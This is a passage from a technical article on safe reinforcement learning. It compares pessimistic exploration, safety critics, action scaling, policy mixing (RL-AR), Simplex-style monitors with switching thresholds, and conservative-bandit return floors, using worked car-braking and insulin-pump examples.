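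Both groups tested the effect of removing the pessimism. On the pendulum and on a pole attached to a moving cart, ActSafe committed no violations during its ten exploration episodes, while a version that used the model's average forecast did. Vignola and colleagues found the same with their method. They also had a remote-controlled race car learn to drive around a stack of tyres, choosing its actions 60 times a second. Starting from recorded real drives, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its cost budget in three runs. This version used an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof for Gaussian processes does not apply to it.

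Larger tasks also need a source of initial data. When ActSafe learned to steer simulated robots from camera images, it first collected 200,000 steps without enforcing safety. These steps were under 5% of its data, but collecting them at the car's two decisions per second would take about 28 hours of driving. A real car would need a supervised test track or existing recordings for this phase.

Neither proof fits a hard limit well, because both concern expected cost. The sampling-based method assumes an initial policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every plausible model, which rules out the zero budget that a hard limit requires. ActSafe's theoretical rule for adding new policies has a similar problem, because each policy that behaves differently needs some unused budget. Vignola and colleagues name limits on individual states as a goal for future work.

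### Scaling the noise to the margin

A simpler approach leaves the policy unchanged and reduces the random noise added to its actions. The car's margin is its spare distance, x − v²/10. Suppose the controller uses full noise when the margin is at least 10 m and reduces the noise in proportion to the margin below that. At 44 m and 20 m/s the margin is 4 m, so the controller reduces the noise to 0.4 of its full level.

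Suppose the policy brakes at 4 m/s² here, and its full exploration noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². By the calculation for the action filter, the car has to brake at 2.92 m/s² or more in this step to stay in its safe set. It leaves the safe set if the noise weakens the braking by more than 1.08 m/s².

| Noise scale | Standard deviation | Chance of leaving the safe set in this step |
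|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 m/s² | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 m/s² | 0.36% |
| 0.23 | 0.23 m/s² | about 0.0001% |

Scaling the noise to 0.4 makes an unavoidable collision about 40 times less likely at this step, but one in 280 such steps still leads to one. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some risk remains at any scale above zero. Cutting off the noise at 1 m/s² would keep this action safe, but the designer has to calculate the braking limit to know that 1 m/s² is small enough, and an action filter already does that calculation.

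The scaling also does not correct the policy itself. If the car is at 44 m and the policy keeps its speed constant, the car leaves its safe set even without noise.

### Estimating the risk from experience

When there is no formula for the margin, the learner can train a *safety critic* to estimate the chance that an action leads to a later violation. The critic is trained much like a value function, but with a signal of 1 for a violation in place of the reward. One early method, Conservative Safety Critics, deliberately overestimates the risk and draws new actions from the policy until one has an acceptable estimated risk.

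Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, limit how much an action may change the risk. In the simplest version of their rule, V is the estimated risk in the current state and α is the tolerated risk:

expected change in risk ≤ α − V

If α is 20% and the current risk is 5%, the learner can explore with an action that raises the risk by up to 15 percentage points. If the current risk is 35%, it has to recover by taking an action that lowers the risk by at least 15 points. When a proposed action breaks this rule, the method adjusts it step by step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate.

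The method was tested on two real robots, an arm that had to pick a tomato without hitting a moving obstacle and a humanoid that had to reach for fruit with a natural posture. Each method ran for 50 episodes per task.

| Method | Arm: success | Arm: collisions per episode | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, without safety mechanism | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
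| Conservative Safety Critics | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer, another correction method | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| Adaptive safeguards | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

The safeguards reduced the arm's collisions by more than 90% compared with PPO, but it still averaged 0.24 collisions per episode, or 12 in 50 episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee failure-free training without a model of the plant.

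The critic has two weaknesses that the rule cannot fix. It cannot predict violations until it has encountered some, or at least been trained on data about them. Like most value functions, it also discounts later events, so it underestimates the probability of a collision far in the future.

### When a smaller action is more dangerous

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, scale down the whole action, not just its noise. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each part of the action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It chooses the factor to minimise

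w·Q(s, ρa) − λ·ln ρ

where Q is the predicted cost of the scaled action, and w and λ are fixed weights. The logarithm keeps the regulator from simply reducing every action to zero. If the predicted cost shrinks in proportion to the action, the best factor is λ/(wQ), where Q is now the predicted cost of the unscaled action, or 1 if that is smaller. With λ/w at 0.1, an action with a predicted cost of 0.25 gets a factor of 0.4, and one with a predicted cost of 0.1 or less passes unchanged.

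The method assumes that smaller actions are safer and that doing nothing is safest. This suits the simulated walking and swimming robots in the paper's tests, which had to stay below a speed limit, but it is wrong for the car when it needs to brake. If the regulator scales full braking to 0.4, the car brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s.

On one walking task, a version of the method had 126 times fewer violations during training than the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian, but the method's other version had about twice as many as SEditor, which trains a second network to edit unsafe actions. Violations also continued as training went on. In tests of sensor and actuator noise, the run without noise had a total cost of 199 after 500,000 steps and 412 after a million. Dawood and colleagues describe these costs as bounded, but the second half of training added slightly more cost than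 the first.

For the car, the designer could instead let the regulator scale the difference between the learner's request and full braking. Suppose full braking is an acceleration of −5 m/s² and the learner requests 2 m/s², a difference of 7 m/s². A factor of 0.4 reduces the difference to 2.8 m/s², so the car brakes at 2.2 m/s². The result is a weighted average of the two actions, 60% full braking and 40% the learner's request.

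### Mixing the learner's action with the baseline policy's

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use such an average in a method they call RL-AR:

a(s) = β(s)·a_base(s) + (1 − β(s))·a_learn(s)

The baseline policy controls the plant alone when the weight β is 1, and the learner controls it alone when β is 0. The weight depends on the state, so the learner can have more influence in some states than in others.

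The baseline policy is an MPC controller with an approximate model of the plant. It forecasts 20 steps ahead on most tasks and 100 on a blood glucose task, and the forecast must stay within all the limits. The learner uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions.

A small neural network outputs the weight given to the baseline policy. Before training on the plant, Tian and colleagues set this weight to at least 0.999 in every state. If the baseline policy brakes the car at 5 m/s² and the learner outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², then with a weight of 0.999 the car initially brakes at 4.993 m/s². The averaging also reduces the learner's noise to a thousandth.

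Training repeats the following steps.

1. The plant carries out the mixed action, and the learner stores the result together with the baseline policy's proposal.
2. The learner updates its policy and two separate estimates of the value function from stored steps.
3. It adjusts β in the direction that raises the estimated value of the mixed action, using the lower of the two estimates to counteract inflated values.

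If moving slightly towards the learner's action looks better, β falls. The network for β changes slowly because its learning rate is 60 times smaller than the policy's. Tian and colleagues show that if there is a single best policy and the learner finds it, the right weight is 0.

The method is described as relying more on the baseline policy in states where the learner has little experience, but its update contains no measure of experience. The effect is only indirect, because frequently visited states appear in more updates. Even in those states, the learner may not have tried different actions. With β at 0.999, two proposed accelerations that differ by 7 m/s² produce actual accelerations that differ by only 0.007 m/s². The learner then has to judge actions far from the baseline policy using data that barely depart from it.

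### Failures during training

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR on four simulated tasks. Two involve keeping a patient's blood glucose stable after a meal, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The other two are controlling a chemical reactor and balancing a pole on a cart. An episode ended and counted as a failure when the plant left its safety bounds. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

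| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPC alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SAC, without safety mechanism | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

MPC alone did not fail either, so RL-AR preserved the safety its baseline policy already had. Residual policy learning starts from the same MPC controller but adds the learner's corrections without a weight to limit them, and it failed on every task.

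The comparison with SAC, CPO and SEditor is less fair because they started without the approximate model. Tian and colleagues therefore also trained these three algorithms in the model first. All three then failed less often on the plant, but only SEditor stopped failing entirely, and only on the simpler glucose task.

After training from its safe start, RL-AR had a higher return than MPC on all four tasks. It was about as good as SAC on the pole task and better than SAC on the other three. Early in training, its return on the reactor and pole tasks sometimes dropped below that of MPC.

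A glucose episode without a failure may still have harmed the patient. The large penalty in the reward applies only below 10 or above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and these also appear to be the failure bounds, but doctors treat a level below 54 mg/dL as serious.

### A patient who differs from the model

Tian and colleagues emphasise that RL-AR coped with model errors of more than 60%. On the simpler glucose task, three parameters in the model were wrong. The simulated patient's values were 35% of the model's for p₂ (the rate at which insulin's effect wears off), 71% for n (the rate at which insulin leaves the blood) and 33% for p₃ (the strength of insulin's effect).

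These errors partly cancel out. In the simulation's equations, the total effect of a dose is proportional to p₃/(p₂·n). The first two errors make a dose more powerful and the third makes it weaker, so a dose has only 1.33 times the effect that the model predicts. But the effect wears off over roughly 200 minutes instead of 70.

A separate test varied p₂ and n to imitate different patients. In the range tested, failures occurred only when both were at or below three eighths of their values in the model. When both are at three eighths, a dose has about seven times its effect in the model.

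Tian and colleagues attribute all the failures to the MPC controller, which plans doses using a model that doesn't match the patient. When the model errors were largest, β fell quickly, shifting control to the learner, and the failures stopped. That is encouraging in a simulator, where the next episode begins with a healthy patient, but doctors in a hospital need to prevent the first failure, and at that stage RL-AR gives almost all the weight to the faulty controller.

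### Why mixing does not guarantee the limits

The paper's main theorem limits how much the expected return can change because of the learner's influence:

|V_mix(s) − V_base(s)| ≤ K·(1 − β(s))·Δa

where V_mix and V_base are the expected returns of the mixed and baseline policies, Δa is the difference between the two proposed actions, and K is a constant. The bound concerns return, not violations, and a return can hide a violation. On the glucose task, a failure costs 100,000 points. If the mixed policy gained 1,010 points in each of 99 episodes and lost 100,000 through a failure in the hundredth, its average return would be almost the same as the baseline policy's.

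Another problem with the formula is that it uses β only in the current state, although the return also depends on what happens later. Suppose β is 1 when the car is 60 m from the obstacle and 0 when it is 45 m away. The bound at 60 m is then zero, even though the learner takes over at 45 m and may hold its speed until a collision is inevitable. A valid bound would have to use the largest value of (1 − β)·Δa in any state the car might reach. The constant K also grows with the number of states, so the bound is infinite for a continuous quantity such as blood glucose.

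The average of two safe actions can be unsafe. Suppose the car has to pass at least 1.5 m to either side of the obstacle's centre to avoid it. The baseline policy steers 2 m to the left and the learner 2 m to the right. The car then hits the obstacle at any β between 0.125 and 0.875, and hits it head-on at 0.5. Because β changes in small steps, it has to pass through this range on its way from 1 to 0. If the value estimate correctly predicts the collision, β stops at the edge of the range and the car keeps passing on the left. If the estimate is wrong, the car has to hit the obstacle before the estimate can be corrected.

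Averaging the two actions is less dangerous when braking is the only option. The permitted accelerations then form an unbroken range, so the average of two permitted ones is also permitted. But the learner's action may not be permitted. If it is an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 20 m/s and the baseline policy brakes fully, the baseline's weight β must be at least 0.15 at 52 m from the obstacle, at least 0.63 at 45 m and 1 at 40 m. The update of β does not enforce these values. An action filter placed after the mixing can enforce them, and can also prevent the average from steering the car into the obstacle.

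### When the baseline policy breaks the limits

A baseline policy may come from an old controller, a human driver's records or an MPC controller with the wrong model, any of which may violate the limits. A learner that stays close to such a policy repeats its mistakes. For example, if a car needs 50 m to stop on a wet road but the baseline policy starts braking with only 40 m left, the learner will also brake too late.

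Suppose training chooses the braking point D by minimising the sum of two penalties, (D − 40)² for departing from the baseline policy and w for every metre short of 50 m. The best choice is then D = 40 + w/2, up to a maximum of 50. With w at 10, the car starts braking at 45 m and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. It starts braking at 50 m only if w is at least 20.

It is safer to treat the baseline policy as advice and the limit as a requirement. Each update can first change the policy to increase the return, then move it closer to the baseline policy, and finally correct it until the predicted cost is within the limit. If the prediction is accurate, the car starts braking at 50 m or earlier, however strongly the second step moves the policy toward the baseline. The learner can also weaken that step in states where the baseline policy does badly.

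This still requires recognising the baseline policy's mistakes before they cause harm. RL-AR lowers β when the learner's action has a higher estimated value, but in the glucose test the learner became good enough only after failures. For the car, gentle braking earlier in the same drive can reveal in time that the road is wet.

### What caution costs

A cautious learner explores less of the plant's behaviour, so it learns more slowly and may end up with a worse policy. On the pendulum and cart tasks, ActSafe ended with a lower return than the versions that explored without pessimism. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that mixing reduces exploration and could delay finding the best policy. SAC helps to offset this by encouraging varied actions. RL-AR learned more slowly on the glucose task when it used TD3, a similar algorithm that lacks this feature.

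However, more caution does not always lower the return. Chen and colleagues varied the tolerated risk in a task where a robot arm had to press a button without hitting an obstacle.

| Tolerated risk α | Average return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −222 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | −178 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | −138 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | −196 | 0.0028 |

Lowering the tolerance to 0.2 improved both return and safety, possibly because collisions also interfere with the task. Lowering it further reduced the return and barely changed safety. Returns varied by 60 to 90 points within each setting, so the best value is uncertain, but the strictest setting is not necessarily the safest useful one.

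Some restrictions permanently rule out good policies. Suppose a designer lets the learner choose only actions that a known-safe policy sometimes takes, and that policy starts braking anywhere between 50 and 70 m. The learner can find out that braking at 50 m is the fastest of these choices, but it will never try braking at 42 m.

Enlarging a safe region step by step can also miss some safe policies. Vignola and colleagues note that safe policies may form separate regions with only unsafe policies between them, and their method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy only within a region connected to its starting point. If the car first learns to pass the obstacle on the left, it cannot switch to the right through small, safe changes, because every path in between hits the obstacle. More training will not help, even if passing on the right is quicker, so the designer also has to supply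 a known-safe policy for that side.

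## Handing control to the baseline policy in dangerous states

If the car's distance sensor freezes at 80 m, an action filter keeps approving actions that would be safe at 80 m while the car drives into the obstacle. Reducing exploration doesn't help either, because the estimated risk stays low. The system then has to hand control from the learner to the baseline policy until the danger has passed.

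The usual way to do this is the Simplex architecture. It dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), and the standard reference is Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, here the learner
- a baseline policy that engineers have verified
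- a monitor, also verified, that decides at each step which of the two controls the plant.

Simplex is a form of *run-time assurance*, which enforces the limits while the plant is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verification gets no harder as the high-performance controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This suits a learner, which changes with every update. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the high-performance controller.

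### When to switch

The monitor may leave the learner in control only while the baseline policy could still take over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls an action *unrecoverable* if it would take the plant to a state, within one step, from which the baseline policy cannot guarantee safety.

At 20 m/s, the learner may therefore control the next step only if the obstacle is at least 50 m away, which is the car's stopping distance plus one step. If the switch comes one step late, for example because the distance reading takes half a second to reach the monitor, the car covers another 10 m first, and 50 m becomes 60 m. In general, the learner may stay in control while

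x ≥ v(T + D) + v²/(2b)

where x is the distance, v the speed, T the length of a step, D the delay and b the braking rate. A monitor that ignores the delay approves the learner's action at 50 m and orders the switch at 40 m. The car starts braking at 30 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

This calculation assumes that a limiter keeps the car at or below 20 m/s. If the learner could accelerate at 2 m/s² during both steps, the threshold would be 69 m.

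A fixed threshold is easy to compute, but it ignores what the learner is about to do. Phan and colleagues also describe simulating the proposed action for one step, or computing all the states the plant could reach in that step. Suppose there is no delay and the learner proposes braking at 4 m/s² from 48 m. After one step the car is 38.5 m away at 18 m/s and needs only 32.4 m to stop. A simulation would leave the learner in control, whereas the 50 m threshold would have triggered the switch. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the states the car could reach over a short period and switches if they overlap with an obstacle or with the states another vehicle could reach.

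### When to switch back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the baseline policy keeps control permanently after a switch. A car that braked for an obstacle would then stay stopped even after the obstacle was gone. But if the monitor returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, it can switch back and forth between the two policies.

A higher threshold for switching back reduces this. For the car, it could be 70 m at 20 m/s, which adds the distance the car covers in one more step. Both thresholds fall as the car slows, as the table shows. The last column is for a car that the baseline policy starts braking at 59 m.

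| Speed | Switch to baseline policy below | Switch back at or above | Distance while braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m/s | 60.0 m | 70.0 m | 59.0 m |
| 17.5 m/s | 48.1 m | 56.9 m | 49.6 m |
| 15.0 m/s | 37.5 m | 45.0 m | 41.5 m |
| 12.5 m/s | 28.1 m | 34.4 m | 34.6 m |

Suppose the learner always holds the current speed and each switch takes effect immediately. If the lower threshold applies in both directions, the learner gets control back after one step of braking, because the car is 49.6 m away and the threshold is 48.1 m. One step later the car is 40.9 m away, still at 17.5 m/s, and the monitor has to switch to the baseline policy again. By the time the car stops, six seconds after the first switch, the baseline policy has taken over five times, and the learner has never had control for more than one step at a time.

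With the higher threshold for switching back, the baseline policy brakes for three steps before the learner regains control at 12.5 m/s. The learner then keeps control for two steps, and the baseline policy takes over only three times in total. A larger gap between the thresholds would further reduce the number of takeovers, but would also keep the baseline policy in control for longer.

Phan and colleagues also tried simulating the learner's policy several steps ahead and returning control only if the monitor would not have to intervene during those steps. Under this rule, a learner that is about to repeat its mistake would not regain control, however far away the obstacle is. They note that the choice of rule doesn't affect safety, provided that control is never returned in a state that would trigger the switch to the baseline policy.

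Another option is to wait a fixed time before returning control to the learner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a wait of 12.45 s for a mobile robot, the longest recovery time in its simulations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) replaces the wait with a measure of how far the robot is from its desired state. The learner gets control back once this measure falls below a set fraction of its certified limit, so a small disturbance no longer causes as long a delay as a large one. On some plants, a person has to inspect the problem and approve the return.

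### What triggers the switch

The most direct trigger for handing control to the baseline policy is a prediction that the system will leave the safe set. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the model and the measurements, so other triggers are based on signs that the model or measurements are no longer reliable.

| Trigger | Example for the car | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exit from the safe set | Less than 60 m left at 20 m/s | Danger that the model or the sensors do not show |
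| Disagreement among models | Forecast stopping distances range from 40 to 55 m | A wrong forecast that all the models share |
| Unfamiliar input | Snow, when all training data come from dry roads | Danger in familiar conditions |
| Sensor fault | The distance stays at 80 m while the car drives at 20 m/s | Wrong readings that look plausible |
| Missed computation deadline | No checked action after 0.5 s | Wrong results that arrive on time |

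An unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) compared disagreement among value networks with four measures of how unusual the input was, using a controller for a simulated power grid. All five measures distinguished unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones about equally well, but only disagreement clearly tracked how much worse the learner performed. Its rank correlations were 0.61 for lost reward and 0.46 for added cost, while those of the other four measures ranged from −0.22 to 0.11.

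Disagreement also tended to rise when the researchers manipulated the grid's sensor readings. They designed their simulated attacks to lower the estimated return or raise the estimated cost. They did not design any to keep disagreement low, so an attacker who knows about the trigger might still evade it.

To find sensor faults, Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. A frozen reading of 80 m passes both checks. The monitor can detect it by comparing sensors, because a car driving towards an obstacle at 20 m/s should get 10 m closer with every step.

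If a safety check misses its deadline, it should count as failed, because otherwise the learner's action could reach the plant unchecked when the computer is overloaded. Missed deadlines are a particular problem for monitors that compute reachable states while the plant is running, since the computation can take longer than one control period. Jäger and colleagues (2026) do this computation beforehand, and their monitor took at most 4.13 ms per decision, less than a tenth of the control period.

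Designers can also combine triggers. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training physical robots, hands control to the baseline policy if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty about it is too high, and returns it only when both are acceptable again.

### Choosing the threshold

Designers can calculate the threshold for predicted exit from the physics of the plant. A trigger such as disagreement has no such formula, so they have to find its threshold from data. The grid researchers do this in four steps.

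1. Set aside states that are used neither for training nor for the final test.
2. Keep only the critical ones, where the learner does clearly worse than a good reference policy.
3. Compute the disagreement in each critical state.
4. Choose the share of critical states the monitor may miss, and set the threshold so that this share lies below it.

With 50 critical cases and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold lies around the fifth-lowest disagreement score. Because 50 cases are few, the true share of missed dangers could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, even if future cases resemble these. If they don't, it could be higher. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates can be accurate on average but inaccurate in rare, safety-critical situations.

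A low threshold misses fewer dangers but causes more needless handovers. Suppose 10 of the car's next 10,000 approaches are dangerous. A threshold that catches 90% of the dangerous approaches but also triggers on 8% of the harmless ones would give 9 justified handovers, 1 missed danger and about 800 needless handovers. A higher threshold might catch 70% of the dangerous approaches and trigger on 1% of the harmless ones, giving 7 justified handovers, 3 missed dangers and about 100 needless handovers.

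On the simulated grid, a tolerance of 10% led to a handover in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the learner's excess cost in critical states. A tolerance of 20% reduced handovers to 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Handovers may be less frequent on ordinary days, because the tests concentrated on unusual conditions.

The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. A lift door that reopens needlessly wastes a few seconds, so Hobbs and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable there. False alarms are more serious in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery manoeuvre would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find an acceptable threshold, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to.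 The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a threshold found this way is evidence about past cases, not a guarantee. For a hard limit, missing even 1% of dangers may be too much, so the physical check has to remain in place. The threshold also applies only to the networks it was set for. In the grid study, disagreement scores from separately trained networks were not comparable, so the researchers calibrated each model separately. A learner that continues training also needs regular recalibration.

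### What the baseline policy must be able to do

The baseline policy needs a certified region, a set of states from which engineers have shown that it recovers without breaking a hard limit. The monitor hands control to the baseline policy too late if this region is too large, and earlier than necessary if it is too small.

In 2026, Jäger and colleagues reduced this second problem by computing separate regions for different conditions. Their method starts with a small region in which the baseline policy provably brings the robot back to its path. It then divides the other states into cells and computes every trajectory the robot could take from each cell. A cell passes if all its trajectories stay within the limits and reach the small region. The method splits each cell that fails into smaller cells and checks those.

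At run time, the monitor uses only the regions for conditions the robot might encounter before it has recovered. For the car at 20 m/s, the region could begin at 40 m on a dry road and at 50 m on a wet one. The monitor has to use 50 m if the car might reach a wet patch while braking, and may use 40 m otherwise.

The method also allows several baseline policies, and the learner may stay in control as long as at least one of them could recover. For example, the learner may keep control of a car that can no longer brake in time if the car could still steer around the obstacle and engineers have certified that manoeuvre too.

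Simulations alone may miss the worst case. In their 2025 tests, Jäger and colleagues simulated more than a million recoveries and predicted that the robot would stray at most 0.681 m from its path. On a track with sharp turns it strayed 0.936 m, still within the 1 m limit.

Some baseline policies, such as neural networks or MPC controllers, are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace this verification. The system checks the baseline policy's commands before relying on them, so it can tolerate an occasional unsafe one.

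The fault that triggers the switch must not also disable the baseline policy. If the car's distance sensor fails, a policy that waits until the obstacle is 40 m away no longer works, but one that brakes immediately does. Similarly, the baseline policy should run on a separate computer in case the learner overloads its own. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft whose navigation system fails. With up and down reversed in its data, Auto GCAS could pull the aircraft into the ground, so it does not start a recovery while a system it depends on has failed. The pilot stays in control instead, so this approach does not work for a plant without a pilot.

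The baseline policy must also bring the system to a safe state. A car can stop, though preferably not in a motorway lane. An aeroplane can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids other objects. These states may be safe only for a limited time. The aeroplane, for example, will eventually run out of fuel.

When several machines interact, baseline policies that are sound individually can be unsafe together. Suppose two cars drive 20 m apart at 20 m/s, and the rear car's monitor is designed on the assumption that the front car will never brake harder than 2 m/s². If the front car's baseline policy brakes at 5 m/s², the rear car can be in danger before its monitor reacts. In the 2017 component-based paper, each component's switching rule therefore takes into account the assumptions made about the other components.

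### Plants that cannot simply stop

Switching off the insulin pump protects a patient with type 1 diabetes against low blood glucose for a while, but if the pump stays off, glucose rises and the patient eventually becomes seriously ill.

Switching off the pump also takes effect with a delay, because insulin already in the body continues to act. If that insulin will lower the patient's glucose by another 40 mg/dL and the hard limit is 70 mg/dL, the pump has to stop at 110 mg/dL at the latest. If glucose is also falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the sensor lags by ten minutes, the true level is 20 mg/dL below the reading, so the pump has to stop at a reading of 130 mg/dL. The 40 mg/dL corresponds to the car's stopping distance and the 20 mg/dL to the distance the car covers during the delay.

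When the controlled system is a patient, the baseline policy is usually another active treatment, such as a standard dosing schedule, combined with a call for help. The designer can then claim only that the patient will probably stay within the limits for, say, two hours, so a clinician has to respond within that time. If the schedule has caused low glucose in this patient before, the designer can't make even that claim.

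A controller cannot simply shut down a power grid either, because it has to prevent blackouts. The simulated grid's fallback is an optimisation that finds the cheapest action satisfying the modelled limits for the current period, but this does not ensure that a permitted action will exist in the next period. For example, it could empty the batteries just before demand rises. A certified region would have to account for this.

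### How handovers go wrong

Switching to the baseline policy can jolt the plant. If the learner is accelerating at 2 m/s² and the baseline policy brakes fully, the car's acceleration changes by 7 m/s² at once. Increasing the braking gradually is gentler but lengthens the stopping distance. With a third of full braking in the first step and two thirds in the second, the car needs about 50 m to stop instead of 40 m, so the switching threshold rises from 60 m to about 70 m, and the threshold for switching back has to rise too. A PID baseline policy can also cause a jolt if its running sum of errors is out of date when it takes over. Updating that sum while the learner is in control avoids this.

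The baseline policy can also become outdated without anyone noticing, because it is rarely used. For example, if worn brakes can no longer reach the certified deceleration of 5 m/s², the monitor switches too late, just as it would on a wet road. Regular tests of the baseline policy under safe conditions can reveal such changes before an emergency.

The learner may never learn to handle the situations in which the baseline policy takes over. Phan and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum with two learning algorithms. In one version, the baseline policy replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner trained on its own action with a large penalty, and the baseline policy brought the episode to a safe end. After a million training steps, the researchers tested the policies from 1,000 starting states and ended each run at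 the first unrecoverable action. The policies trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with the penalty never did.

The two versions also differed in whether the episode continued after an intervention, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

Phan and colleagues therefore let the learner keep practising while the baseline policy is in control. At each step the learner proposes an action, which the plant does not carry out, and a model predicts the result. If the predicted result is unrecoverable, the learner receives a penalty. This gives it data from the states in which it was overruled, but any errors in the model carry over into the data.

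The learner adds little if the baseline policy is in control most of the time. In a 2025 study by Jäger and colleagues, a mobile robot averaged 0.73 m/s on the track with sharp turns when the learner controlled it alone, but it exceeded its safety limit. With the Simplex architecture, it stayed within the limit but averaged 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the 0.490 m/s of the baseline policy alone. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the small certified region and the long wait before each return. Designers should therefore compare the whole system with the baseline policy alone, and they can leave the learner out if the system performs no better.

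### Switching or correcting

Correcting single actions works well when the model of the plant is reliable and the learner is usually right. At 52 m and 20 m/s, the action filter reduces the requested acceleration from 2 m/s² to 0.93 m/s² and leaves the learner in control, whereas switching to the baseline policy at 60 m would already have started full braking. But some filters take longer to compute than the control loop allows.

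Switching to the baseline policy is better than correcting a single action when the problem lies in the sensors, the model or the learner as a whole, because the correction would leave the cause in place. Switching also suits recoveries that take several steps. For example, the ground collision avoidance system Auto GCAS rolls an aircraft level and then pulls up, and the aircraft could still crash if it returned to the pilot's commands halfway through. A simple, predefined recovery is also easier to verify and needs less computing.

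Zheng and colleagues describe combining the two, correcting isolated violations and switching to the baseline policy for more serious problems. In the car, the filter would reduce the learner's chosen acceleration if it was slightly too high. The monitor would switch to the baseline policy if the distance sensor froze, the filter missed its deadline or no permitted action remained. The filter lets the learner drive closer than 60 m to the obstacle, so the monitor would have to use the filter's stopping condition, with an allowance for its delay, instead of a fixed threshold.

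## Returning to the baseline policy when performance falls

The monitor in a Simplex system responds only to danger, so a learner that stays within every hard limit remains in control even if it performs badly. Suppose the car's baseline policy is now a complete driving policy that cruises at 20 m/s, starts braking 60 m from an obstacle and earns an average return of 100 per drive. A learner that hesitates at every junction might average 90 without coming close to a collision.

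A single drive can't show that performance has fallen, because returns also depend on traffic. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the worse policy still gets the higher return in more than a third of one-to-one comparisons. The decision to return to the baseline policy must therefore be based on many drives.

### A floor under the total return

One approach caps the total loss while the learner explores. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) developed this approach for bandits, problems where the learner repeatedly chooses among options and its choice does not affect later rounds. Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new website content without ever earning more than 10% less than its current site would have earned.

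For the car, the rule is

total return after n episodes ≥ (1 − α) · n · R_b, for every n

where R_b is the baseline policy's average return and α is the share the operator is willing to lose. With R_b at 100 and α at 0.05, each drive raises the required total by 95. A drive under the baseline policy earns 100, so it adds 5 to a spare budget. An exploratory drive that might earn nothing uses up 95.

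| Drives so far | Guaranteed total | Required total | Spare budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with the baseline policy | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 |
| and 1 exploratory | 4,000 | 3,895 | 105 |
| and 2 exploratory | 4,000 | 3,990 | 10 |
| and 3 exploratory | 4,000 | 4,085 | −85 |

The learner can make two exploratory drives, but it must then run the baseline policy for another 17 drives before it can make a third. It can also regain budget by learning more about the policies it has tried. If later data show that the two exploratory policies earn at least 90 on average, the spare budget rises from 10 to 190, exactly enough for two more exploratory drives with a worst case of 0.

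Wu and colleagues prove that alternating between building up the budget and exploring is better than the simplest strategy, which is to build up the whole budget first and then explore freely. Their algorithm explores whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget allows it and otherwise runs the default option. With this algorithm, the floor adds a fixed amount to the reward lost during learning, whereas building the budget first multiplies that loss.

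### Why the rule is harder for a plant

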